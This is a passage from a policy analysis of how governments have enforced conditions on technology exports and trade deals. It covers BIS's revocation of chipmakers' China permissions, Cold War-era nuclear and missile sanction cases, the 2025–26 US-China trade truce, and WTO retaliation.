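On 24 November 2026 a federal jury in New York convicted Huawei and three subsidiaries of violating Iran sanctions, lying to banks, laundering money and stealing trade secrets. The trial lasted three months, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026). The verdict came seven and a half years after BIS listed Huawei. BIS could move quickly because it did not need a conviction, but by the time the jury found a breach, the main trade penalty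 was already in place and Huawei had adapted to it.

### The chip plants that lost their status without a breach

A validated end-user is a company that BIS has approved to receive certain controlled goods at named sites without individual licences. Samsung and SK Hynix held this status for their memory-chip plants in China, and TSMC held it for its plant in Nanjing. BIS widened the programme in 2023 to cover most of the American equipment, software and technology that these plants needed.

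On 2 September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security published *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* in the Federal Register. The notice ended the validated end-user status of Samsung's Chinese subsidiary, SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiary, and the former Intel plant in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought. It took effect 120 days later, on 31 December. TSMC was not one of the three companies, but its status also ended on 31 December, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*.

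The notice contains no allegation that any of the companies had diverted equipment or broken a condition. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said only that a committee of several departments had decided to remove them. In *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), BIS called the programme a loophole that gave foreign chipmakers a privilege no American-owned plant had. China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of selfishness and of using export controls as a tool.

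BIS estimated that the change would produce 1,000 more licence applications a year and 495 hours of extra paperwork, or about half an hour per application. Those hours exclude the time a plant might wait for an answer. Jie (2025) reports in *South Korea's Samsung, SK hynix brace for fallout* that industry sources feared disruption to production.

The disruption was smaller than it might have been because BIS granted Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences to bring in equipment during 2026. Cao (2025) reported in *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* that TSMC also received one, which covers the Nanjing plant's supplies without a separate licence for each vendor. SK Hynix's licence limits quantities and excludes equipment for expanding capacity or upgrading technology, according to Nam (2026) in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*.

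The switch to annual licences means that equipment deliveries must stop at the end of the year unless BIS approves another licence, whereas under the old status they could continue until BIS intervened.

The companies therefore have a reason to buy equipment while they still can. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Samsung and SK Hynix were increasing their spending on existing production lines in China through 2027, even though access to Western tools had become less predictable. Demand for NAND, the type of memory used for long-term storage, may also explain the spending.

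### The dispute over Dalian

SK Hynix built a new cleanroom, a dust-free hall for making chips, at its Dalian plant in 2023, the year the United States widened the company's standing permission. The hall was still empty when the permission ended. According to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026), SK Hynix argues that installing machines there would not add capacity because the hall already exists. The Commerce Department had not formally refused a licence by November 2026, but its under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, maintained that he would not allow American tools for expansion.

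SK Hynix could bargain with its American subsidiary's plan to spend about $45 billion on two memory plants in New York State. The subsidiary, Solidigm, wanted revenue from Dalian to help pay for them. Its executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, attended one of the first meetings, where officials reportedly seemed eager to find a solution.

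Solidigm dropped the New York site in early December 2026, when the licences had still not been granted, according to The Straits Times' *SK Hynix drops plans for US$45 billion chip factory in New York*. A weaker NAND market also contributed, and a federal tax credit was due to expire at the end of the year. At the time, controversy over the data-centre company Megaspeed had increased scrutiny in Washington of China's access to American technology.

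The episode suggests that governments do not always give way to economically important companies. American officials held to a restriction even though it put a $45 billion investment at risk. The evidence is limited, however, because Solidigm had not finally committed to the investment and might have withdrawn for commercial reasons. Officials were also refusing a new benefit, which tends to be easier than punishing a breach because no factory has to close.

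Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that Washington is imposing large burdens on the companies whose investment it needs. Chinese state media used the dispute to urge South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure.

### What compliance is worth afterwards

BIS withdrew part of the chipmakers' access without accusing them of anything, which reduced what they could lose by committing a later breach. For the data-centre operator in the earlier example, losing three-tenths of its access this way would be enough to make cheating worthwhile, even if it still thought it had a 90 per cent chance of being suspended if caught.

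Uncertainty about future renewals further reduces the value of compliance. If a compliant company sees a 10 per cent chance each year of losing access for political reasons, it has a 27 per cent chance of losing it within three years. That is also just enough to make the threat fail in that example.

Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC probably won't start diverting equipment as a result. They have large businesses outside China that depend on American technology and goodwill, so they would lose much more than access for a few plants. The precedent matters more for buyers with less at stake elsewhere, or for those deciding how much to invest based on an American permission. G42, for example, must renew its licence-free access to AI chips by April 2027 and cannot assume that a clean record will be enough.

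Compliance still had some value. BIS gave the chipmakers 120 days' notice, while ZTE had 33 days between formal notice and the ban. BIS also said in August 2025 that it intended to license the equipment needed to run the chipmakers' existing plants, and it did so for 2026. Huawei received no comparable assurance. But BIS had stated only an intention, and the permission has to be renewed every year. In early November 2026, with eight weeks left on the current licence, SK Hynix was still negotiating for permission to maintain the Dalian plant in 2027.

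## What happened when important countries broke technology conditions?

A government has more ways to resist punishment than a company such as ZTE. It can retaliate, turn to another supplier or withhold help that the punishing country needs. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the United States confronted several governments over secret weapons work or sales of weapons technology, and threatened their access to American reactors, aid, satellites or markets. These governments differed in how much they depended on the United States and how much it needed them, so comparing them gives a rough test of whether a target's dependence or its importance decides the outcome.

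### South Korea's reprocessing plant

A 1956 agreement barred South Korea from reprocessing American nuclear fuel without American consent. Reprocessing separates plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, from spent reactor fuel. In April 1975 South Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons. That same month it signed a contract with a French company for a small reprocessing plant. American officials calculated that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs, according to records in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017).

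The plant itself did not break a rule. The IAEA approved safeguards for it in September 1975, according to *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024). The breach was the secret weapons programme that American intelligence believed the plant would serve, but the United States could not publish its evidence. One State Department bureau questioned how far the government could legitimately press a treaty member to give up a plant with a plausible peaceful use.

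South Korea refused to cancel the contract in September and again in October. In *Korean Reprocessing*, a November memo to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, Habib and Lord (1975) proposed threatening to withhold $249 million in credits for the country's second power reactor, Kori-2, while leaving existing fuel contracts, private nuclear trade and the security relationship alone. They suspected that South Korea thought the United States was bluffing, and conceded that other suppliers reduced American leverage. President Park Chung-hee's government therefore had reason to put both *q*, the chance of punishment, and *L*, the value of what it would lose, fairly low in the deterrence condition.

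The American ambassador delivered the threat to South Korea's prime minister on 9 December. He added that the United States would not let South Korea reprocess American fuel and that the purchase would affect future nuclear cooperation. By the end of the month, Park had offered to shelve the plant while the two governments discussed that cooperation, according to *The Failed Plan* (Han, 2023). South Korea cancelled the contract in January 1976.

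Other suppliers had changed their position by then. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, postponed signing the agreement after seeing American intelligence. The French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, held back approval of the reprocessing plant, and between 10 and 12 December the French company told a South Korean official about the delay. Choi and Lee conclude that South Korea gave up once it saw that France would not deliver. France wanted American help with ballistic missiles and computers, so the United States had something to offer in return. Kissinger later agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had dealt the programme a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

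South Korea's missile programme suggests what might have happened if France had gone ahead. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) reports that when the United States opposed the sale of a Californian rocket-propellant plant, South Korea bought the manufacturing technology from a French company instead. The South Korean government was again under pressure from the United States, but this time another supplier was willing to sell.

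Historians also disagree about what persuaded Park. Han credits the offer of nuclear energy assistance and argues that nobody has shown that American security guarantees changed Park's mind. Hayes and Moon think Park backed down mainly because the United States had demonstrated its commitment to defend South Korea, notably with a huge show of force after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in August 1976. Part of the disagreement is about timing. Han's evidence bears mostly on the cancelled plant, but Park did not suspend the weapons programme until December 1976. The show of force came after the plant was cancelled, so it could have influenced only the suspension.

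By the time of the suspension, American officials had also warned that the programme threatened the alliance, whose loss would have been a much larger penalty than $249 million. The CIA thought the weapons team's poor progress had made Park more willing to stop. Some related work continued after 1976, partly because President Carter decided in January 1977 to withdraw American nuclear weapons and an army division from South Korea. The reassurance that had helped to stop the programme had therefore lasted only a few months. Missile development resumed that September.

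### Taiwan's repeated promises

Taiwan broke its promises more often than South Korea did. In 1973 its foreign minister assured American officials that the government had dropped the idea of a reprocessing plant. The declassified records in Burr (2007), in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, trace what followed:

- In 1976 the United States found that Taiwan was secretly seeking reprocessing technology. Taiwan promised in September to stop all such work.
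- Early in 1977 an inspector found an unmonitored exit from the fuel pond of Taiwan's research reactor, through which someone could have removed fuel. Taiwan accepted a list of American demands in April.
- In 1978 American experts saw signs of a secret uranium enrichment programme. Chiang Ching-kuo, Taiwan's leader, promised that his government had no intention of developing nuclear weapons.
- In 1988 American officials discovered a hot cell, a shielded room for handling radioactive material, that violated the earlier understandings. The United States insisted that Taiwan dismantle it and shut down the reactor.

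In 1977 the United States demanded far more of Taiwan than an ordinary export condition would. Taiwan had to suspend the reactor, end work that could lead to weapons material, send its plutonium to the United States and place all its present and future nuclear facilities under the two governments' nuclear agreement. By May it had closed a suspect laboratory and stopped the reactor, which restarted only after the United States set new terms. Chiang complained that the United States treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

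Taiwan relied on the United States for its defence and for nuclear supplies, so it had a lot to lose. Its dependence also made cheating easier to detect, because a less dependent government could have refused American inspections. American teams inspected Taiwan's laboratories year after year, and the CIA recruited agents inside its nuclear research institute. The institute's deputy director disappeared with his family in January 1988, shortly before the hot cell was discovered. Burr contrasts Taiwan with India and Pakistan, where the United States lacked the power to redirect nuclear activities.

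The United States also had an unusually strong reason to act. It was trying to establish diplomatic relations with Beijing, and a Taiwanese bomb could have wrecked that effort, so ignoring a breach would have harmed US interests more than confronting Taiwan.

American protection only partly explains Taiwan's restraint, because the United States was withdrawing that protection at the time. It broke diplomatic relations in January 1979 and gave notice that it would end the defence treaty. That month a senior Taiwanese official argued at a defence symposium for developing nuclear weapons, saying "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer". Others at the meeting opposed him, and American inspectors found nothing suspicious when they visited in May. Taiwan still wanted American arms and reactor fuel. However, the 1988 discovery shows that pressure had not ended all the prohibited work.

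### Miller's study of dependent states

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller finds that American sanctions rarely stopped nuclear programmes already under way but deterred other states from starting them. He uses data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and a new dataset of American sanctions against nuclear programmes.

According to Miller, leaders who depended on American trade, aid or protection could foresee the penalty for seeking nuclear weapons after the late 1970s, when Congress wrote the threat of sanctions into law and the United States began carrying it out. Most of them therefore did not try. The governments that went ahead were largely those with little to lose, so the sanctions they faced usually failed, as Drezner's argument about threats would predict.

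The number of new programmes fits this account. Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have since, according to Nicholas Miller of Brown University. He also finds that states dependent on the United States became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after the policy changed.

Dependent states may have had other reasons for restraint, though. Many were allies under American protection, which gave them less need for a bomb. The timing supports Miller's argument, because South Korea and Taiwan pursued weapons in the early 1970s despite American protection. But supplier governments also agreed in the mid-1970s to restrict exports of sensitive nuclear technology. A state that did not pursue weapons after 1980 may have feared sanctions, or it may have been unable to buy a reprocessing plant.

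South Korea and Taiwan are hard to reconcile with a rule that threats don't stop existing nuclear programmes. Miller (2014) accounts for them in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* by arguing that a believable threat can stop a programme if the state depends on the United States and underestimated the chance of sanctions when it started. South Korea fits this explanation well because it thought the United States was bluffing. By the same argument, a chip buyer that always expected to be punished but cheated anyway is unlikely to change course when the penalty arrives.

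### Pakistan's aid came and went

Pakistan's case shows that a threat to withhold aid can weaken when the country making it needs the violator's help, even if the breach continues. In April 1979 the Carter administration cut off most aid to Pakistan under a US law that barred aid to countries importing uranium enrichment technology without full international safeguards. Pakistan had been buying parts for an enrichment plant from European companies. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for American weapons to the Afghan resistance. Congress let the president waive the law, and in 1981 the Reagan administration agreed to a six-year aid package worth $3.2 billion.

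Congress tried to limit this leniency in 1985 with the Pressler Amendment, which reversed the default so that most aid would stop unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush signed the certificates through 1989, while Pakistan's programme advanced. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush declined to certify, and the aid stopped without a further vote in Congress. The cut-off also blocked delivery of F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered.

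Pakistan relied on American aid throughout the 1980s, so its dependence cannot explain why the penalty disappeared and came back. Its importance to the United States explains this much better. Evidence about the weapons programme had also become harder to dismiss by 1990, which may have left Bush less able to sign. Still, making punishment the default does little to prevent leniency when a president can avoid it with one signature a year.

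The second cut-off came too late to stop the programme. Pakistan already had most of the technology it needed, and it tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, two weeks after India.

### India and the right to take technology back

India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States had provided heavy water for the reactor. India called the test a peaceful explosion, but Canada ended its nuclear assistance. The cut-off slowed India's civilian nuclear industry, but India kept the reactor and ran it until 2010.

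The United States was slower to act. It kept sending fuel to two American-built power reactors at Tarapur, even after a 1978 law required countries buying American nuclear supplies to accept inspections of all their facilities. India refused them. In 1982 the two governments arranged for France to supply the fuel, so the reactors kept running and the United States avoided an open break with India.

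India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. The United States imposed sanctions but lifted them within a few years, by which time it saw India as a partner in balancing China. In 2008 the countries that restrict nuclear exports exempted India from their usual conditions, and the United States signed an agreement to supply India with civilian nuclear technology. India placed more of its power reactors under inspection but kept its weapons.

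American law requires such agreements to include a right of return, under which the supplier can demand its material and equipment back if the buyer tests a nuclear device. It is one of the few clauses in technology trade that try to reach goods already delivered. Article 14 of the agreement with India surrounds the right with conditions:

- The United States must consult India and consider whether India acted because of a changed security situation or in response to another country's actions.
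- It must pay fair market value for whatever it takes back, along with the costs of removal.
- Ending the whole agreement requires a year's notice, although cooperation can stop sooner if consultations fail.

In the same agreement, the United States promised to help India build a reserve of fuel for the lifetime of its reactors and, if supplies stopped, to join India in asking Russia, France and Britain to restore them. President George W. Bush told Congress that these commitments were political rather than legally binding. If the United States honoured them, India would lose much less from a breach.

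The right of return would also be hard to use. Unused fuel can go back to its supplier, but a working reactor is radioactive and fixed in place, and the United States could not remove one without India's cooperation. Taiwan is a more convincing example of recovery. It gave up nuclear material and shut its reactor under American pressure because refusing would have endangered a relationship it needed. AI chips are far easier to move than a reactor, but the country that supplied them would still need the buyer, or the buyer's government, to hand them over.

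### China's missile sales

In June 1991 the United States sanctioned two Chinese state companies for transferring missile technology to Pakistan. It also held up exports of satellites, satellite parts and high-speed computers to China. The restrictions ended in March 1992, after China promised to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of governments, not including China, that restrict missile exports.

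In August 1993 the Clinton administration found that China had transferred parts of its M-11 missile to Pakistan. It imposed sanctions that again blocked satellite exports. American law set a harsher penalty for supplying complete missiles, but the administration said it lacked enough evidence to find that China had done so. Hughes, an American satellite maker that used Chinese rockets for launches, lobbied to have the restrictions lifted. The administration waived them in November 1994, after China promised not to export missiles able to carry a 500-kilogram payload at least 300 kilometres.

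China's pledges were concessions, and its policy did become more restrictive, but verification was weaker. In 1999 American intelligence agencies publicly concluded that Pakistan had M-11 missiles. In November 2000 the United States waived the penalties for past transfers in return for another promise. Less than a year later, it sanctioned a Chinese company for new dealings with Pakistan.

China could expect a pause in satellite and computer exports followed by a negotiated waiver. It depended on these goods much less than Taiwan depended on American protection, and the American companies that lost sales argued for lifting the restrictions. The United States restored access in return for statements about future policy, which did not improve its chances of detecting the next transfer. It could have demanded inspections or a long period of good behaviour first.

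### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled machines for shaping ship propellers. The Norwegian state arms company Kongsberg supplied the controllers. Both sales violated CoCom rules. CoCom was a committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to Communist countries. The companies had described the machines as simpler models to get permission. American officials said the machines helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines.

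The case became public in 1987, and the US Senate voted overwhelmingly that summer to ban Toshiba's products. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Japan prosecuted Toshiba Machine and barred it from exporting to Communist countries for a year. In September, Japan strengthened its export control law, raising the maximum prison sentence from three years to five and the maximum export ban from one year to three. Norway also passed a stricter law that December.

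Japan therefore changed its enforcement almost a year before Congress enacted a penalty. The final law, in August 1988, was much milder than the Senate's proposal. It banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years, but mainly restricted the parent companies' sales to the US government. Toshiba had lobbied hard, with help from American manufacturers that used its components.

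Lobbying spared the parent company but didn't undo the reforms, because Japan had already passed them. Congress had also made its threat over a problem that a government could fix. Japanese officials couldn't retrieve the machines from the Soviet Union, but they could punish the seller and make the next sale riskier.

### Dependence and importance

| Target | Condition and breach | American response | Result |
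|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1975–76 | Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty while pursuing weapons | Threatened reactor credits, nuclear cooperation and later the alliance | Cancelled the plant and suspended the programme |
| Taiwan, 1976–88 | Repeatedly broke promises to avoid weapons-related work | Inspections and demands backed by nuclear supply and security ties | Gave new assurances in 1976 and 1978 and closed facilities in 1977 and 1988, but did some prohibited work in between |
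| Pakistan, 1979–90 | Imported enrichment technology and advanced towards a bomb | Cut aid, restored it, then cut it again | Built and tested weapons |
| India, 1974–2008 | Used a peaceful reactor for a nuclear test | Gradual loss of supply, then a new agreement | Kept its weapons and regained access |
| China, 1991–94 | Transferred missile technology, including after a pledge | Suspended satellite and computer exports, then granted waivers | New pledges, but further transfers |
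| Japan, 1987–88 | Toshiba Machine broke allied export rules | Threatened access to the American market | Stronger Japanese enforcement |

A country's dependence on the United States seems to have mattered most in determining whether it gave way, and its importance seems to have mattered most in determining whether the United States kept up the pressure. South Korea, Taiwan and Japan, which relied on American protection and trade, all conceded. India and China depended less on the United States and gave up less. Pakistan needed American aid but was exempt from the penalty for most of the 1980s. These are only six cases, and they are well known partly because they were dramatic, so they cannot establish a general rule.

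Japan and South Korea were important to the United States as well as dependent on it, so they resemble today's Gulf chip buyers more than Taiwan did. The United States penalised both countries in ways that stopped short of breaking the relationship. It threatened one reactor loan to South Korea before it raised the future of the alliance, and it punished Toshiba's subsidiary more heavily than Toshiba itself.

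In at least two cases, the availability of another supplier mattered more than the size of the American threat. South Korea held out while it expected a French plant, and India kept its reactors running on French fuel. Strict export rules can also create competing suppliers. In their memo, Habib and Lord acknowledged that US reactor makers had lost the Brazilian market partly because of strict American export rules, and that some people saw the policy as self-defeating because the lost sales had also reduced American influence.

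Restoring what a sanction took away can be difficult too. Miller (2019) recommends making relief prompt and meaningful, with export credits if necessary, and keeping nuclear demands separate from other disputes. South Korea received a similar offer, under which cooperation on power reactors would continue if it gave up one plant. Pakistan's access, by contrast, depended more on the war in Afghanistan than on its own nuclear conduct, so it had little reason to think that restraint would secure American aid.

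## How have snapback terms in trade deals been used?

In the nuclear and missile disputes of the 1970s to 1990s, governments often chose the penalty only after finding the breach. Trade negotiators more often agree on the penalty beforehand, partly because a government can raise a tariff at its own border without having to recover anything. Trade deals therefore offer several tests of snapback terms, including a two-way test still under way between the United States and China.

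### The US-China truce

When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, each agreed to suspend restrictions his government had recently announced. They released separate accounts instead of a joint text, and Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* describes the accounts as generally consistent. In the central exchange, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, which had been in force for six weeks, and China suspended its October 2025 export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics.

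The truce also had other parts:

- China promised general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users, according to The Star's *Rare earth curbs, chip probes paused* (2025).
- The United States took 10 percentage points off its tariffs on Chinese goods and held another tariff at 10 per cent until 10 November 2026, according to EY's *US President announces new trade and economic deal with China* (2025).
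- Both governments suspended port fees on each other's ships for a year, as China Briefing's *US and China Reach Trade Concessions Following Trump-Xi Meeting* reports.

When BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, it set a date for the rule's return in the same Federal Register notice and did not make that return depend on Chinese conduct. Officials who wanted to keep the truce therefore had to publish another rule before that date.

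Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 23 September 2026 that the truce would run until 10 January 2027, and BIS moved the Affiliates Rule's return to the same date. China's Commerce Ministry extended until 27 January the suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to Voice of America. If the Affiliates Rule returned on 10 January, China would have 17 days to bargain before its ban came back by default, although it could also act sooner.

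The two governments describe the mineral concession slightly differently. The White House said in 2025 that the general licences amounted to removing China's earlier controls. A year later, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research organisation, told Voice of America that China had suspended restrictions aimed at the United States but kept its licensing system and a ban on sales to the American military. China could therefore use licensing to slow exports even during the truce.

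Bessent said in September that China was buying the 25 million tonnes of soybeans it had pledged but falling short on other farm goods, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The United States extended the truce anyway, and days later the two governments announced tariff cuts on $60 billion of goods. The Business Times' *China, US agree to cut tariffs on US$60 billion of goods* (2026) reports that China's choice of products seemed designed to help it meet a $17 billion commitment to buy American farm goods.

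Keeping the truce was a reasonable response to a shortfall in farm purchases, since American manufacturers could have lost their mineral supplies if it had lapsed. But it also shows a weakness of a snapback that restores all suspended measures at once on a fixed date. Small breaches are likely to go unpunished because neither side can use the snapback without risking the whole exchange.

### A rule against evasion becomes a bargaining chip

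BIS wrote the Affiliates Rule to stop blacklisted companies from buying through subsidiaries. The rule adds up ownership stakes, so a firm would be covered if one listed company owned 30 per cent of it and another owned 20 per cent. Under the truce, however, whether the rule applies depends on relations between Washington and Beijing, not on a subsidiary's record of diverting goods.

BIS suspended the rule for listed parties everywhere, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS issues one year suspension of new Affiliates Rule*. The concession therefore also benefited companies outside the bargain, including subsidiaries of listed Russian and Iranian companies, though separate Treasury sanctions still cover some of them.

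It is hard to tell how much enforcement the United States gave up. BIS estimated that the suspension would reduce licence applications by 245 over the year, which is not many. But that figure would not include risky sales that exporters might have dropped rather than apply for a licence.

There is a good argument for the trade, since rare earths and gallium matter to American chipmakers and weapons producers, and the United States obtained them by suspending a rule that it can bring back. The rule's possible return has also had some effect on exporters. According to the National Law Review, a former BIS official said major companies were already updating their contracts ahead of 10 January.

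The suspension has also given blacklisted companies more than a year to prepare. The rule depends on ownership rather than control, so a blacklisted company could sell part of a subsidiary, keep 49 per cent and still direct it through board seats. The rule would not automatically apply to that subsidiary, though an exporter would have reason to look at it more closely.

A more lasting problem is that enforcing the rule now puts mineral supplies at risk. If BIS found widespread diversion through subsidiaries in December 2026, it could add the offenders to the Entity List one by one, but reinstating the general rule could end the truce. National Law Review predicts that the rule will remain a negotiating tool.

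### What Malaysia and Cambodia signed

On 26 October 2025, four days before the Busan meeting, the United States signed reciprocal trade agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia. Both countries promised to open their markets to American goods, and the United States promised a set tariff rate on theirs. Both also accepted obligations on export controls, but Malaysia's are broader.

Article 5.2 of the World Trade Institute's *Malaysia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". Malaysia must also prevent its companies from backfilling, which means selling goods that American companies are no longer allowed to sell. Article 5.2 of the World Trade Institute's *Cambodia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* requires Cambodia to align only with relevant controls, case by case, when the United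 States asks.

Neither agreement attaches a specific penalty to these duties. If one government considers that the other has broken any provision, it may review the agreement and act under its domestic law. It should first seek consultations "when practicable". One government's opinion is therefore enough to trigger a penalty, and no panel checks that opinion. The agreements don't limit the penalty or say how it would be lifted.

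Malaysia's agreement contains one explicit snapback, in Article 5.3. If a new trade deal between Malaysia and another country jeopardises essential American interests, and consultations fail, the United States may terminate the agreement and restore the tariff announced in April 2025. For Malaysia that tariff was 24 per cent, compared with 19 per cent under the agreement. Malaysia would also lose its zero tariff on 1,711 types of product, which made up about 12 per cent of its exports to the United States in 2024, according to Nation Thailand's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026). Cambodia's version allows termination with six months' notice but does not mention restoring a tariff.

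The drafters wrote a snapback triggered by a rival trade agreement but left export-control failures to the general clause. The Malaysian agreement offers a small incentive for good enforcement, because the United States "may" consider Malaysia's cooperation when administering its own export controls. The United States is not obliged to do so, and Malaysia is now among the countries where BIS requires a licence for most AI chip sales.

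The agreement had not been tested as a treaty by July 2026 because Malaysia had not ratified it. The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026) reported that month that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, still planned to consult members of parliament before a decision. The agreement enters into force 60 days after both governments confirm that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they choose another date.

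### The threat to South Korea

South Korea's 2025 deal with the United States set most tariffs at 15 per cent in return for $350 billion of investment. On 26 January 2026, Trump announced on social media that he would raise the rate to 25 per cent on South Korean cars, timber, medicines and other goods because the country's parliament had not passed the law needed to carry out the deal. He did not accuse South Korea of refusing to invest, and he did not use any formal dispute procedure before announcing the increase.

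Such a threat puts pressure on a government quickly, but it also shows how little protection a deal gives if the country making the threat alone decides whether the other is acting fast enough. The threat also soon ran into a legal obstacle.

### How the Supreme Court changed the power to reimpose tariffs

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorise Trump's tariffs, as Free Malaysia Today's *Govt assessing developments after Trump's tariffs struck down* (2026) reported. He had relied on the act to set a rate for any country by executive order, without an investigation or hearing. The general tariffs in the 2025 deals were based on the act, but those on cars and timber rest on a national security law.

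The ruling weakened several snapbacks. The tariff that Article 5.3 would restore against Malaysia came from an emergency order, so the president could no longer impose it on that basis. In the truce with China, part of the American concession was a promise not to charge a higher emergency tariff, which the president turned out to have no power to charge. The truce survived, probably because each side still had export controls to suspend.

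Johari declared in March that the Malaysian agreement was "null and void", according to Malay Mail's *Johari* (2026). But Nation Thailand noted that Malaysia had received no formal notice from Washington, and by November Johari was relying on the agreement again. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) quotes him arguing that Malaysia should keep the benefit of being among the first to sign.

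The administration rebuilt its tariffs in stages. It first charged 10 per cent on all imports under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows such a tariff for 150 days. A uniform rate cannot be used to punish one country for breaking its promises. As the Section 122 tariff ran out in July, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) imposed tariffs of 10 or 12.5 per cent on 60 economies for failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. It did so under Section 301 of the same act, which covers unfair foreign trade practices and requires an investigation. Malaysia received the lower rate, according to The Star's *Malaysia among 17 economies subject to lower 10% US Section 301 tariff* (2026).

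On 25 November 2026, USTR proposed further Section 301 tariffs on 14 economies, this time over excess manufacturing capacity. It published two rates for 11 of them. Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026) explains that the higher rate would apply if USTR found consultations and existing commitments unsatisfactory. The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production, retains 15% cap* (2026) reports that China's rate would double if its truce with the United States broke down.

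| Economy | Proposed rate | Higher rate held in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Up to 18% | Up to 25% |
| Cambodia | Up to 18% | Up to 25% |
| South Korea | Up to 15% | Up to 25% |
| European Union | 15% | Up to 20% |
| China | Up to 20% | Up to 40% |

The proposal keeps South Korea at 15 per cent for now, with a reserve rate of 25 per cent, the same rate Trump threatened in January. USTR reversed the default for Vietnam, India and Singapore, which have no finished agreement, so they face the higher rate unless they reach a deal.

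If USTR adopts these tariffs, they will be closer to a real snapback than the emergency tariffs were, because the size of the penalty is public and linked to commitments. The trigger is still vague, since USTR has not defined "unsatisfactory" and would decide for itself what counts.

The legal route is much slower, at least the first time. USTR opened the investigations on 11 March 2026 and will hold its hearing on 25 January 2027, so any duty will take effect at least 320 days after the investigations opened. Once a tariff is in place, moving to the published higher rate should be quicker than starting again. The courts could still interfere. A panel of the Court of International Trade heard a challenge to the July tariffs in September and had not ruled by late November. The challengers argue, among other things, that USTR made no findings about individual countries, which may be why it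 issued 14 separate notices the second time.

The higher rate could be costly for Malaysia, which exported about 233 billion ringgit of goods to the United States in 2025. Seven extra percentage points on all those exports would add about 16 billion ringgit a year in tariffs, but the actual figure would be well below this because the proposal exempts semiconductors and many other products. Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026) reports that Malaysia will keep negotiating into early 2027 to hold its total rate to 19 per cent.

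The United States probably could not use this tariff to punish lax chip controls. USTR justified it as a response to excess factory capacity, and an importer could argue in court that chip diversion is unrelated to that. The penalty would also fall on makers of rubber gloves and furniture, who have no influence over what happens in data centres.

### Retaliation through the World Trade Organization

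The World Trade Organization (WTO) has an older procedure that limits who can seek a penalty and how large it can be. A government that loses a case gets a reasonable period to change its policy. If it fails to comply, the winner can ask to withdraw trade concessions of equivalent value, and arbitrators settle any dispute about the amount. The WTO approves the request unless every member objects, including the government that made it. The penalty therefore goes ahead by default, as it did under the Iran clause, but only after independent judges have found a breach.

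In 2002 arbitrators allowed the European Union to retaliate against about $4 billion of American trade a year over tax breaks for exporters. The EU started in March 2004 with a 5 per cent duty on selected goods and raised it by one percentage point a month. Congress repealed the tax breaks that October but kept some of them for a transitional period. The EU then suspended its duties but arranged for some to return automatically if the WTO ruled against the transitional breaks. The WTO did so in early 2006, and Congress repealed the remaining breaks in May, when the duties were about to return.

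This is one of the clearest cases of a snapback working against a powerful target. The EU had already shown that it would impose the duties, a neutral body had ruled on the breach, and American companies knew the date their losses would start. It also helped that the United States could comply by changing a tax law, a step everyone could check.

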